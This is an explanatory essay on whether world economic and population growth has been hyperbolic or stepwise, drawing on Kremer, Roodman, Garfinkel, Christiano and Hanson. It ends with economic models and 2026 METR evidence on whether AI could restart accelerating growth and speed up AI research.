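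The peak year also partly reflects the choice of formula, because Yakovenko's modified version always puts the peak in the year when the original hyperbola would have become infinite. It also makes the decline a mirror image of the rise. Nothing in the data requires either feature. The United Nations, which projects population from births and deaths, expects the peak in the mid-2080s. Yakovenko accepts that the decline could come a decade or two later than 2030 and considers such a delay minor on the scale of human history. That is reasonable for describing history, but it limits the formula's use for forecasting.

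### Garfinkel's doubts about the early data

All these curves depend on estimates of numbers that nobody counted. Historians can build on censuses from ancient Rome and China, but for earlier periods they have only archaeological traces and guesswork. McEvedy and Jones acknowledge this in a passage that Roodman reproduces: "we haven’t just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often."

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) reports that, as far as he could tell, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all go back to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Seven of Kremer's 38 population figures fall in that period, which covers the spread of farming, the first cities and the invention of writing. Garfinkel also examined several archaeological datasets that he believes economists had not used before. Most of them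 do not clearly show hyperbolic growth, and he thinks the best-grounded ones are at least weakly in tension with it.

He accepts that growth accelerated in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but argues that there is almost no evidence that this continued an older trend. A one-off transition from slow to fast growth would fit the data at least as well, and would give much less reason to expect another acceleration.

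It doesn't take a large mistake to erase the earlier trend. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, replying to Garfinkel, pointed out that the apparent acceleration between prehistory and the Middle Ages disappears if the estimate for AD 1 is wrong by a factor of 1.5. Kremer's figures confirm this:

| Assumed population in AD 1 | Growth per year, 10,000 BC to AD 1 | Growth per year, AD 1 to 1500 |
|---|---|---|
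| 170 million (Kremer's figure) | 0.037% | 0.061% |
| 255 million (half as much again) | 0.042% | 0.034% |

Growth sped up by more than half using the first figure, but slowed down using the second. Christiano thinks the real error could easily be much larger than a factor of 1.5.

Kremer defends his regression by pointing out, correctly, that errors of a few hundredths of a percentage point hardly affect a line fitted to growth rates of up to 2%. But the acceleration he reports before 1500 is also only a few hundredths of a percentage point, so the regression would give nearly the same answer whether or not that acceleration happened. Its result is robust for the last few centuries, but it provides little evidence about the ten thousand years before them.

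Christiano accepts that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use, but unlike Garfinkel, he concludes that we should simply be less certain about that period. He argues that the reliable data since 1500 still show growth repeatedly speeding up. He regards continuous but bumpy acceleration as a simpler starting assumption than a few separate eras of steady growth, which need more adjustable numbers to describe. He also distrusts the radiocarbon evidence. Researchers estimate a period's population from the number of dated remains, and Christiano suspects that this estimate becomes unreliable when people change how they live and what they leave behind, as they did when they took up farming.

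### Does B have to equal 1?

Garfinkel tests the claim that the growth rate was proportional to the size of the economy, meaning that B equals 1. Roodman, who doesn't assume this, replied that what matters is whether B is greater than zero, because any positive value makes growth speed up as the economy gets larger and sends the curve to infinity. His own estimate of B is only 0.55, and it still produces an explosion this century. Rejecting B = 1 would show that Kremer was wrong about the exact form of the relationship, but not that growth had failed to accelerate.

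He is clearly right about the mathematics, but it is very easy to get a positive B for the whole record. Suppose that output had grown at 0.05% a year until 1700 and at 3% ever since. The economy would have been small while growth was slow and large while growth was fast, so a curve fitted to the full record would give a B well above zero and predict an explosion, even though the growth rate had changed only once. To distinguish this history from one of steady acceleration, we need to know whether growth was already speeding up before 1700 or has continued to speed up recently. For the period before 1700, we would have to rely on the figures that Garfinkel criticises.

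Roodman concedes much of this. He is open to the idea that growth accelerates in episodes, and gives significant weight to the possibility that no more are coming. He also says the data are so poor that we may learn no more from sophisticated statistics than from an ordinary argument. He argues for using an explicit model because people can see when it fails, as his did for the 19th century.

### How far back does the acceleration go?

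It is fairly clear that growth has sped up over the last 500 years. In Kremer's figures, population growth rose from about 0.25% a year in the 16th century to 0.6% in the early 19th and 2% in the 1960s. Output accelerated even more, because income per person began to rise as well. The acceleration was gradual, taking several centuries, and continued despite major setbacks such as the Thirty Years' War. Even growth of 0.25% a year can't have been typical of earlier history, because a population growing at that rate doubles every 280 years, and doing so since 10,000 BC would have produced trillions of people long before 1500.

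Average growth before 1500 must therefore have been very slow, but a low average is compatible with steady acceleration, long flat stretches, or booms and collapses that cancelled out. Farming probably did raise growth above its Stone Age level. Kremer estimates growth at below 0.001% a year before 10,000 BC and 0.037% a year in the ten thousand years after, and a 50% error in one estimate would not close that gap. Nobody knows much about how growth changed between the start of farming and 1500. "Ten thousand years of accelerating growth" is a reasonable guess, and forecasters should not present it as an observation.

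The data for recent decades are good, but their interpretation is open. Population growth has been slowing for more than half a century, and the slowdown looks set to last as long as richer people choose smaller families. Output growth has levelled off since 1990 compared with Roodman's model. Roodman does not think anyone can tell whether that is permanent or a pause of a century or so, because earlier slowdowns ended in new bursts of invention.

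Even a correct account of past acceleration would not be enough to predict future growth. One version of Roodman's model includes natural resources that a growing economy uses up. In that version, output accelerated sharply, much as it did in the real record, and then collapsed as the resources ran out. Someone living in that simulated economy could not have known from the past growth curve alone whether to expect explosive growth or a collapse.

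## Does history move through ever faster eras?

The long record of growth can also be read as a few eras of steady growth, each far faster than the one before. The economist Robin Hanson, who built the best-known model of this kind, calls these eras *growth modes*. His model produced the forecast of a world economy that doubles every few weeks.

### Hanson's eras of steady growth

Hanson started from a history of world output by the economic historian Brad De Long. De Long had estimated ancient output from population, since most people in the past lived close to subsistence. Hanson replaced the oldest figures with newer ones, which put the population at about 10,000 people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BC. That gave him 54 data points.

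He first tried adding several exponential curves together. For example, an economy might have an old sector of size 1,000 that doubles every 1,000 years and a new sector of size 1 that doubles every 100 years. For centuries the new sector makes no visible difference. After about 1,100 years it overtakes the old one, and the growth rate of the whole economy soon rises almost tenfold, although each sector's own growth rate stays constant.

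A sum of four such curves fitted the record with an average error of 1.8%. The best single hyperbola had an error of 10% and became infinite in 2004. But one of the four curves, which doubles every 58 years and dominates from 1730 to 1903, matches no obvious era. Hanson thinks it appears only because industrial growth arrived too gradually for a simple sum of curves to fit.

He therefore tried a more flexible way of combining the old and new parts of the economy, which economists call a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function:

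output = (old^a + new^a)^(1/a)

When a is 1, this is ordinary addition. When a is larger, the new part tends to replace the old and the switch is sharp. When a is between 0 and 1, the two parts complement each other and the switch is slow. The growth rate of the whole economy is a weighted average of the two parts' growth rates, and a determines how quickly the weight shifts to the larger part. For farming, the best-fitting a was 2.4, so by the time farming was ten times as large as hunting, its growth rate had over 99% of the weight. For industry, the best-fitting a was 0.094, so an industrial part ten times the size of the old economy would have only 55% of the weight. Hanson finds this difference plausible because farmers and hunters competed for land and labour, while better farming released workers for industry.

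The CES version needs only three economic eras and has an average error of 1.7%. For comparison, Hanson adds an earlier era in which the largest animal brains grew.

| What grew | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up over the previous era |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – |
| Hunting economy | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 152 times |
| Farming economy | 909 years | 4856 BC | 246 times |
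| Industrial economy | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 144 times |

The world economy has never doubled in 6.3 years, the figure in the last row. It was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote. The figure in the table is shorter because, in his model, the change from farming to industry is still under way, and industry became the larger part only in 2020.

### The forecast of a doubling in weeks

The speed-ups in the table are fairly similar, and Hanson assumes that the next one will be similar. Dividing 6.3 years by 144, 152 or 246 gives a new doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. An economy that doubled every two weeks would grow about 67-million-fold in a year.

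Even a gradual switch to a faster era would feel sudden. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, Hanson considers a switch as gradual as the one to industry. Growth might be 6% in 2040 and rise in 2041 by no more than its usual yearly fluctuation. It would then rise noticeably, to 8% in 2042, 14% in 2043, 50% in 2044 and 500% in 2046.

Hanson became more cautious as he revised the paper. In May 2000 he wrote that the world economy "will likely see" such a change within a century. In the later version, quoted in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, he wrote "could see" instead, with a doubling time of roughly two weeks or less. In what appears to be that version's abstract, he claims only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days.

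### How fragile the forecast is

The forecast of a doubling time of weeks depends on choosing the CES version over the sum of four curves, though it fits the data only slightly better. Both versions have eight adjustable numbers, and their average errors differ by a tenth of a percentage point. In the sum of four curves, the unexplained 58-year curve splits the arrival of industry into two smaller speed-ups, of about 15 times and 4 times. If the next speed-up could resemble any of the four in that version, the new doubling time could be about three weeks, five weeks, one year or four years. A four-year doubling means growth of 19% a year, which would be extraordinary but far slower than a doubling in two weeks. Hanson's *Long-Run Growth Trends* (June 1998) gave a range of one month to four years.

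The sample is also tiny, since only two of the speed-ups, to farming and to industry, are changes from one economy to another. The third is a comparison between an economy and the brains of the largest animals, which Hanson accepts are not directly comparable. The industrial speed-up is also only 60-fold if industry's doubling time is the 15 years that economists observed rather than the model's 6.3 years.

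Hanson mixes the two figures in *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum. He writes that an economy doubling every 15 years would double in "a week to a month" if it grew 60 to 250 times faster. But 15 years divided by 250 is about three weeks, and divided by 60 is three months. His range is roughly right only for an economy that doubles every six years.

Hanson tested the models on the past. Fitted only to data up to 1900, the sum of four curves predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it actually grew 37-fold. The CES version, which he prefers, predicted 22-fold, mainly because it put the switch to industry in 2060 instead of 2020. The first result is impressive, but Hanson already knew what the 20th century looked like when he chose the form of the model.

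The years since Hanson wrote offer a better test. If industry became the larger part in 2020, the CES formula implies growth of about 5.7% in that year, or a doubling every 12 or 13 years. World output took 19 years to double in the period ending in 2019, so the world economy as a whole showed no sign of approaching a six-year doubling time. If the forecast started from the observed pace and kept a speed-up as large as in Hanson's table, the forecast doubling time would roughly triple, to between about four and seven weeks.

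His dates are even less precise. He assumes that each era lasts for a similar number of doublings, but his dates range from 1963 to 2162 depending on which version he uses, which era he compares with and what he counts. Three of them had already passed when he published.

### One step or steady acceleration?

We need some reason to think that the past consisted of eras before we ask what the next one will look like. Garfinkel finds a single step around the Industrial Revolution at least as plausible as a long acceleration, and he names Hanson's eras as the neatest alternative to a hyperbola. In the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Christiano explains why the extra parameters, or adjustable numbers, in Hanson's model count against it.

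A model with more parameters can fit a wider range of data, so a close fit is weaker evidence for it. Hanson's model of eras has eight parameters, while Roodman's hyperbolic model has about four. Someone who considers the two kinds of model equally likely before seeing any data must spread their belief in eras over every possible combination of growth rates, starting sizes and transitions, so any particular combination starts with a very low probability. It is therefore unfair to choose between the best-fitting set of eras and the best-fitting hyperbola only by which fits more closely. Christiano adds that people consider a three-era model only because of the traditional story of two revolutions, which rests on the same sort of guesswork that Garfinkel criticises in the population data.

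Garfinkel replies that the traditional story is supported by more than estimates of world output. Foragers who move around cannot accumulate much capital. Farming societies got nearly all their energy from plants and muscles, and organised research played almost no part in their growth. In modern countries, a single obstacle, such as bad political institutions, can hold growth down for decades, and growth can surge once it is gone. He does not think the gradual rise since 1500 counts against a step change in growth, because a change that took several centuries to spread around the world would look gradual in the global figures. The one-time arrival of potatoes and maize from the Americas also raised population in those centuries.

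Christiano accepts that farming might have been a real step, since farming could overtake foraging as a source of food. He is less convinced about industry. Garfinkel lists seven ways industrial societies differ from farming ones, and Christiano argues that if these had changed independently, growth would have risen smoothly. Garfinkel answers that they did change within the same few centuries, whether or not anyone can fully explain why. He cites the historian Robert Allen, who argues that expanding trade raised English wages, which made labour-saving machines worth inventing in a country with cheap coal.

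Christiano's objection works very well against Hanson's exact curves, but much less well against the loose claim that something changed between 1500 and 1850, which needs hardly any parameters. But a forecaster can't get a doubling time to extrapolate from the loose claim. Garfinkel himself guesses that growth within each era was messy, with a rough upper limit on its speed. He thinks this is a more likely alternative to a hyperbola than clean exponential eras.

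The same broad pattern can also fit other growth curves. In 1960, Edward Deevey drew population growth as three waves and expected each to level off. *Explaining the Mechanism of Growth in the Past Two Million Years* (2017) also divides the same period into three stages, but finds hyperbolic growth within each and no stagnation at any point.

### Another acceleration is possible either way

If growth follows a hyperbolic curve, it should continue to speed up. If it rises in steps, there have been two so far, and nothing in the data indicates that the second was the last. Garfinkel doubts that growth is hyperbolic, but he thinks someone fully convinced of the step view should put the chance of at least one more jump above 50%.

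Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, points out that growth in steps can even lead to infinite output. Suppose the next era doubles every two weeks and lasts for ten doublings, or 20 weeks, and that each later era is 150 times faster than the last. The second era would take less than a day, the third a few minutes, and infinitely many eras would fit into about five months. Hanson doesn't expect this, because he thinks growth would reach physical limits within a few decades at most.

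The two views differ more over what to expect in the meantime. AI Impacts notes that growth within the current era should be slower than on a continuously accelerating curve, but that a much faster era might begin at some point. The step view gives very little indication of when. Two jumps in two million years would make the chance of a jump in the next century about 1 in 10,000. But we could also measure time in doublings of output. In Hanson's 2008 article, output doubled nine times under hunting, seven under farming and ten so far under industry, which makes two jumps in 26 doublings. Output now doubles about five times a century, so by this measure the chance is roughly one in three.

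Christiano prefers to count in economic doublings, arguing that a faster economy reaches its next jump sooner. That is reasonable if growth causes the jumps, for instance by making the economy large enough for a new way of producing things. Hanson similarly suggests that farming may need a certain density of hunters, and industry a certain number of farmers. If jumps instead depend on a rare invention or a lucky combination of institutions, counting doublings may be little help in predicting the next one.

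*Superintelligence Reading Group* observes that there is no agreed explanation for both earlier jumps. Hanson's curves don't supply one. Roodman complains that, read literally, they imply that the beginnings of farming and industry were already growing, too small to notice, among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago. Hanson sees a weak hint in the history of science, because the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output still took around a century to double. He expects machines that replace human labour to cause the next jump, but he bases this on economic reasoning about labour, not on the growth record. When Finney reposted Hanson's 2004 essay, he asked how it fitted with another Hanson essay, which concluded that the world economy is slow to absorb even a technology as broadly useful as the computer.

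Cold Takes accepts that there is no strong reason for eras to follow a regular pattern in timing or speed, and treats Hanson's extrapolation as a best guess.

### Patterns that go back to the Big Bang

Going further back in history could add to the only two economic jumps available to study. Hanson bases his brain era on fossils, which suggest that the largest animal brain has doubled in size about every 34 million years since animals became common. His 2004 essay adds the expansion of the universe, with the distance between galaxies doubling every ten billion years. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson proposes an era of growing genomes before the brain era.

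These additions make the pattern longer without making it much more reliable. The quantity that grows changes from distance to genomes to brains, and then to people and their output. For brains, Hanson uses the largest brain, although the size of a typical animal has hardly changed. The universe has also completed barely one doubling, so it doesn't fit his rule that eras last a similar number of doublings.

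The idea that history is speeding up toward a definite date is much older than computers. In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams proposed a "law of acceleration", based on how quickly the world's coal output was doubling. According to Fisher and Severini, he extended it to human thought and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. A steady doubling never becomes infinite, so Adams needed another rule. He supposed that each phase of history lasts for the square root of the number of years in the phase before. A mechanical phase of 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, would lead to an electrical phase of about 17 years and another of about 4, and thought would reach its limit in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted a century longer, the limit would move to about 2025. The rule's results also depend on the unit of time. In months, the mechanical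 phase lasts 3,600, and the square root of that is 60, so the electrical phase would last only five years.

The French philosopher François Meyer announced a law of acceleration in 1947. Roodman reports that Meyer's evidence from human history consisted of four dates at which he thought development had surged: 4500 BC, 550 BC, AD 1100 and 1750. The gaps shrink by a factor of about 2.5 each time. If they kept shrinking at that rate, infinitely many surges would occur before about 2190.

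The inventor Ray Kurzweil took the idea furthest with his "law of accelerating returns", which runs from just after the Big Bang through the first chemical structures, life, brains capable of abstract thought and human technology, to a predicted merger of human and artificial intelligence in the mid-2040s. Kurzweil accepts that any single technology follows an S-curve, growing slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. But he argues that as each one levels off, a new technology with a steeper curve takes over, so progress as a whole keeps accelerating.

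The physicist Theodore Modis, who had compiled lists of milestones himself, objects that the whole sequence may be one large S-curve, which looks almost exactly like exponential growth in its early part. In a standard S-curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the ceiling has been reached, so at 5% of the ceiling the rate is only 5% lower than at the start, a difference too small to see in rough data. At half the ceiling the growth rate has halved, and from then on each year adds less than the one before. Modis concluded that the pace of change was already near its peak. His objection shows that Kurzweil's milestones can't rule out a ceiling, but they can't be used to locate one either, and Modis's date for the peak depends on the same kind of list.

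### How a list of milestones can create acceleration

Any list of milestones also depends on who chooses them and when. People know more about recent events and tend to include more of them. Suppose one important event has happened in a country every 100 years for the past 6,400 years, and all 64 mattered equally. A historian there lists only seven of them, choosing events more sparingly the further back in time they are.

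| Years ago | Events that happened | Event on the list | Gap before the next event on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,201–6,400 | 32 | 6,400 years ago | 3,200 years |
| 1,601–3,200 | 16 | 3,200 years ago | 1,600 years |
| 801–1,600 | 8 | 1,600 years ago | 800 years |
| 401–800 | 4 | 800 years ago | 400 years |
| 201–400 | 2 | 400 years ago | 200 years |
| 101–200 | 1 | 200 years ago | 100 years |
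| 0–100 | 1 | 100 years ago | – |

The gaps halve each time, and if they kept halving, infinitely many events would have to happen before today. Yet nothing in this country has sped up. A historian using the same method a thousand years earlier would have found the gaps shrinking to nothing in their own time.

A list that converges on the date when its author was writing is suspicious. Kurzweil published his forecast for the mid-2040s in 2005, and 40 years is almost no time on a scale of nearly 14 billion. Meyer's dates converge more than two centuries after he wrote, so a bias toward the author's own time does not fully explain them. But he used only four dates, and could have got almost any pattern by replacing one or two.

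Hanson raises the problem in the 2004 essay and answers it fairly well. He identifies his eras by changes in a measured growth rate, not by how important an event seems. This rules out fire, language, writing, cities, printing, steam engines and electricity, because none of them clearly changed the long-run growth rate on its own. A historian choosing events by importance would be unlikely to leave out all of them. Hanson's method gives good reason to treat farming and industry as real changes in speed, but it doesn't cover the eras before humans, where he had to choose what to measure as well as when the growth changed.

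*Testing My Growth Model* (Overcoming Bias) proposes checking the model against the hunting era, when human capacities should have grown fairly smoothly for two million years, apart from temporary disasters. Its evidence for this smooth growth so far is two early population estimates and a genetic study that could not rule out exponential growth.

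## Why would AI make growth accelerate again?

Most people who expect AI to speed up growth again think growth sped up in the past because more people have more ideas, ideas raise output, and for most of history extra output fed more people. This loop weakened in the 20th century, when richer families began having fewer children, and AI might restore it.

### The loop from people to ideas to output

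Three assumptions are enough to make growth accelerate:

output = technology × people^a

growth rate of technology = g × people

people = output ÷ subsistence income

In the first line, a is less than 1 because land is fixed, so each extra farmer adds less than the one before. In the second, g is a constant because everyone has the same small chance of inventing something. The third line holds if populations grow until people are back at subsistence.

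Suppose a is one half. Doubling technology then lets the land support four times as many people, so the population's growth rate is twice technology's. Technology's growth rate is proportional to the number of people, so the population's growth rate is too. This is hyperbolic growth with B equal to 1, the pattern Kremer looked for in his population data.

Ideas have this effect because any number of people can use the same idea at once, whereas only one farmer at a time can use a plough. Roodman illustrates this with an economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. In each generation, every input grows by an amount equal to output, so all four inputs double in the first generation. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises from 1 to 4. In the next generation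 each input triples, from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold to 36. A generation later, output reaches 1,764. If technology had stayed at 1, output would have doubled each generation, from 1 to 2, 4 and 8, which is ordinary exponential growth.

Kremer found some support for the link between population and ideas by comparing regions that rising seas had cut off from each other at the end of the last ice age. By about 1500, the Old World, with the most people, had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania. But the Industrial Revolution began in Britain, even though China had far more people. Population seems to be a better guide to the pace of invention over thousands of years than to where the next breakthrough will happen.

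### Where the loop broke

Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, according to Roodman, and has since fallen by half. Rich societies still invest their extra output in machines and schools, but they no longer use it to raise more children.

They kept research growing anyway, partly by giving more of their workers research jobs. But research has diminishing returns. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, use a standard equation for this:

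growth rate of technology = constant × (research effort)^λ ÷ technology^φ

Here λ measures how much extra research effort speeds up progress, and φ measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. The ratio λ/φ matters most, and Erdil and Besiroglu put it at about 0.32 for the US economy, using work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues. At that value, each time technology doubles, it takes nearly nine times as much research effort to keep it improving at the same percentage rate. If research effort grows by 3% a year, technology growth settles at about 1% a year.

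The equation fits the recent past better than a hyperbola does. It implies that growth stays steady as long as the number of researchers rises at a steady rate, and slows when that rise stops. Erdil and Besiroglu see this as evidence for the theory, although they also give some weight to the view of some economists that institutions matter more than the number of people having ideas.

### How AI could close it again

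If a firm could buy a machine that does a researcher's job, output could once again pay for more researchers, and nobody would have to wait twenty years for them to grow up. Machines that do other kinds of work would have a similar effect on production. Erdil and Besiroglu represent such an economy as

output = technology × capital^β

where capital includes the AI systems that have replaced workers. Growth is hyperbolic if λ/φ + β is greater than 1.

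Suppose the economy doubles every input that money can buy. Doubling research effort eventually multiplies technology by 2^(λ/φ), and doubling capital multiplies output by 2^β. If output more than doubles as a result, the next round of investment can be more than twice as large, and growth speeds up. The table compares three cases.

| Economy | λ/φ | β | Sum | Output after doubling what money can buy |
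|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines but not workers, as today | 0.32 | 0.3 | 0.62 | 1.5 times |
| AI workers, with strongly diminishing returns to capital | 0.32 | 0.6 | 0.92 | 1.9 times |
| AI workers, with no diminishing returns to capital | 0.32 | 1 | 1.32 | 2.5 times |

The first row favors acceleration in today's economy by assuming that money can buy any amount of research, yet the sum is still well below 1. AI changes the result by raising β, without making ideas easier to find. The natural value of β is 1, since a second copy of every factory and every AI worker should produce as much as the first, but any value above 0.68 would bring the sum above 1.

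Erdil and Besiroglu also show that growth could be very fast without any new technology if AI workers were cheap enough. They estimate that hardware that can do as much computation as a human brain costs about $15,000. If that bought the equivalent of an average American worker, the economy could grow by more than 30% a year by investing about 20% of its output, as Western countries often have. At $150,000 per worker, it would have to invest everything it produced. The estimate depends on AI software using computation as efficiently as the brain does, which is uncertain.

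Growth of 30% a year is the usual threshold for "explosive" growth. Tom Davidson used it in a 2021 report. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, he tentatively gave explosive growth a 30% chance this century if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. Erdil and Besiroglu give about even odds that widespread automation will happen and lead to explosive growth by 2100. They warn against putting much confidence in this figure, because it relies on applying the models far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

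More recent papers examine which kinds of progress the loop needs. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) finds that runaway growth is possible when data and capital accumulate together, because more data lets machines take over more tasks and the extra output provides more data and capital. Data or capital alone gives only finite growth. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds that AI systems doing AI research can sustain the acceleration only if they come to need less compute as well as becoming more capable. Without that efficiency gain, a fixed stock of computers supports a fixed number of automated researchers, and progress slows as ideas get harder to find.

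It also gives a simple test for whether such a loop can sustain itself, which is how many times the supply of automated research labour doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If the answer is less than one, each round of progress supplies less research labour than the next round needs. The figure of 0.32 for the whole US economy would clearly fail this test, so a loop confined to software would need much better returns than research in general.

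### What if some tasks cannot be sped up?

These models assume that AI can do nearly all the work. Suppose instead that a product takes 100 hours to make, and AI speeds up only the tasks that take 80 of them. If nothing can speed up or replace the other tasks, they are a bottleneck, and the product will still take at least 20 hours to make.

| Speed of the automated tasks | Hours needed per product | Output from the same workforce |
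|---|---|---|
| As before | 100 | 1 |
| 2 times | 60 | 1.7 |
| 10 times | 28 | 3.6 |
| 100 times | 20.8 | 4.8 |
| Instant | 20 | 5 |

If AI made 80% of the work instant, output could rise at most fivefold, and only if every displaced worker could move to the remaining tasks. Most of that gain would come from the first tenfold speed-up. After that, automating more tasks would help far more than speeding up the same ones further. The limit would be twentyfold if AI made 95% of the work instant, and a hundredfold at 99%.

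The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones brought this argument into the debate about AI. In their model, essential tasks that are hard to improve can hold growth down even when machines do almost everything else, although growth can still explode if AI fully automates both production and research. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call such tasks "weak links". Their model has a number, σ, for how easily more of one task makes up for less of another, and they set it below 1. With two tasks and σ at one half, the formula is

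output = 1 ÷ (1/first task + 1/second task)

If people complete one unit of each task, output is 0.5. If a machine then completes an infinite amount of the first task, output rises only to 1.

The best evidence for this view comes from the history of computing. A desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, as Charles Jones points out in a passage quoted by Conversable Economist (2026). But its user is nowhere near 100 million times more productive, and US growth stayed at around 2%.

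Jones and Tonetti also try to measure how much automation has contributed to growth. They estimate that machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performs. If American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while machines and people kept improving at their actual rates, 87% of the productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened. So better machines did little for growth unless they also took over new tasks. The estimate depends on knowing which tasks firms automated and when. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to measure this, and they call the measurement "heroic".

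A bottleneck limits how far output can rise, but not necessarily how fast it gets there. A fivefold increase over 20 years means growth of 8.4% a year, but over five years it means 38%, which counts as explosive. The limit can also rise. If the share of work that only people can do halved every year, maximum output would double every year. This may be the intuition behind a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), growth in that model can become infinite despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

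*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes that the last weak link will be people checking AI's work, and that this oversight would prevent infinite growth even if it were only 1% of all work. It would, but by the arithmetic above, the economy could still become a hundred times larger. Erdil and Besiroglu complain that arguments for bottlenecks rarely include an estimate of how much growth the bottleneck would allow. The estimate matters here because the limit is so far above current output.

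### How Britain escaped from land

The fivefold limit assumes that nothing can replace the slow tasks, and the Industrial Revolution is a good test of that sort of assumption. Before then, land limited almost everything in the British economy, because it supplied the food, the wood for heating, the fodder for horses and the wool for cloth.

*Explosive growth from substitution* uses a 2025 study by Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson to argue that Britain grew by ending its dependence on land. From 1750 onward, population, wages and the stock of capital all rose quickly, but land rents stayed almost flat. If the economy had needed land as much as before, competition for it would have raised rents sharply. The most likely explanation is that coal and steam power had begun to replace wood, muscle and the fields that supplied them. The timing fits, although imports probably helped too, since British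 mills spun cotton grown on American land. Farming had also raised output enormously thousands of years earlier, but without making land any less important.

AI could substitute for labour as coal substituted for land. In Britain, a bottleneck that had lasted for thousands of years gave way once a substitute appeared, so today's weak links are not necessarily permanent. The British case gives less reason to expect rapid change, because English productivity grew very slowly in the first decades of the Industrial Revolution. Once land mattered less, growth depended on the supply of workers instead. If the economy no longer needed workers, growth might then be limited by energy or chip production.

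Labour also has many more uses than farmland, so it may be harder to replace. *Explosive growth from substitution* accepts this and suggests tracking both AI's share of the economy and the share of income that goes to workers in AI's supply chain, from chip design to power stations. The size of the workforce could stop limiting growth if AI's share became very large and its supply chain needed hardly any workers. AI's share is still small, and apparently nobody has seriously estimated labour's share in its supply chain. Across the whole economy, labour's share of income has not fallen much in the 2020s.

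### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The loop could close in AI research well before it closes in the wider economy. In 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gathered direct evidence about this by spending months examining the AI company Anthropic from the inside. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises these findings and adds that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop a further acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

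Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop into stages. Better models supply more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and the effort produces better models. He thinks METR's findings show that the step from better models to more labour is much stronger than he had believed. They are weaker evidence on whether extra labour is useful without more computers for experiments. Progress doubled even though Anthropic's training computation did not grow any faster, which counts against computing power already being a tight limit. But a shortage of computing power could still cap progress at several times today's pace. He concludes that the evidence favours accelerating progress but that it "could still go either way".

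*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists other possible limits, including data and the parts of research that still need people. A twofold speed-up is little evidence about those limits. In the 100-hour example, making half the work instant would double the speed, but the other half could still be a firm bottleneck. The figures for programming at Anthropic look similar. According to METR's *Notes*, the company reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as before AI. From this, METR's Thomas Kwa infers that individual researchers are plausibly more than twice as productive, a much smaller multiple than eight.

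The speed-up may also have a simpler cause, namely a new training method. In November 2026, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of comments, that OpenAI's models had sped up by a similar factor in 2024. OpenAI introduced models trained to reason step by step that year, when AI coding agents were still too weak to be the cause. Anthropic's models sped up only in late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit later. A single jump from a new training method would not be evidence of a loop. This objection is serious, and answering it probably requires some of the evidence that Anthropic withheld.

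METR's other findings of November 2026 concern what AI can do, regardless of who or what improved it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measure of *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model can complete about half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the people who set these times as professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity with about five years' experience on average. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. At that pace it grows tenfold in a year.

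The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

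The models did worse when success was a matter of judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff did not consider any of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a research direction requires the same kind of judgement, so it could be the step that limits the pace of everything else. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also finds a large gap in everyday work. At an 80% success rate, the horizons extrapolated from METR's results are 33 times longer than the figure OpenAI reports for its own internal use of AI, and 41 times longer than Google's.

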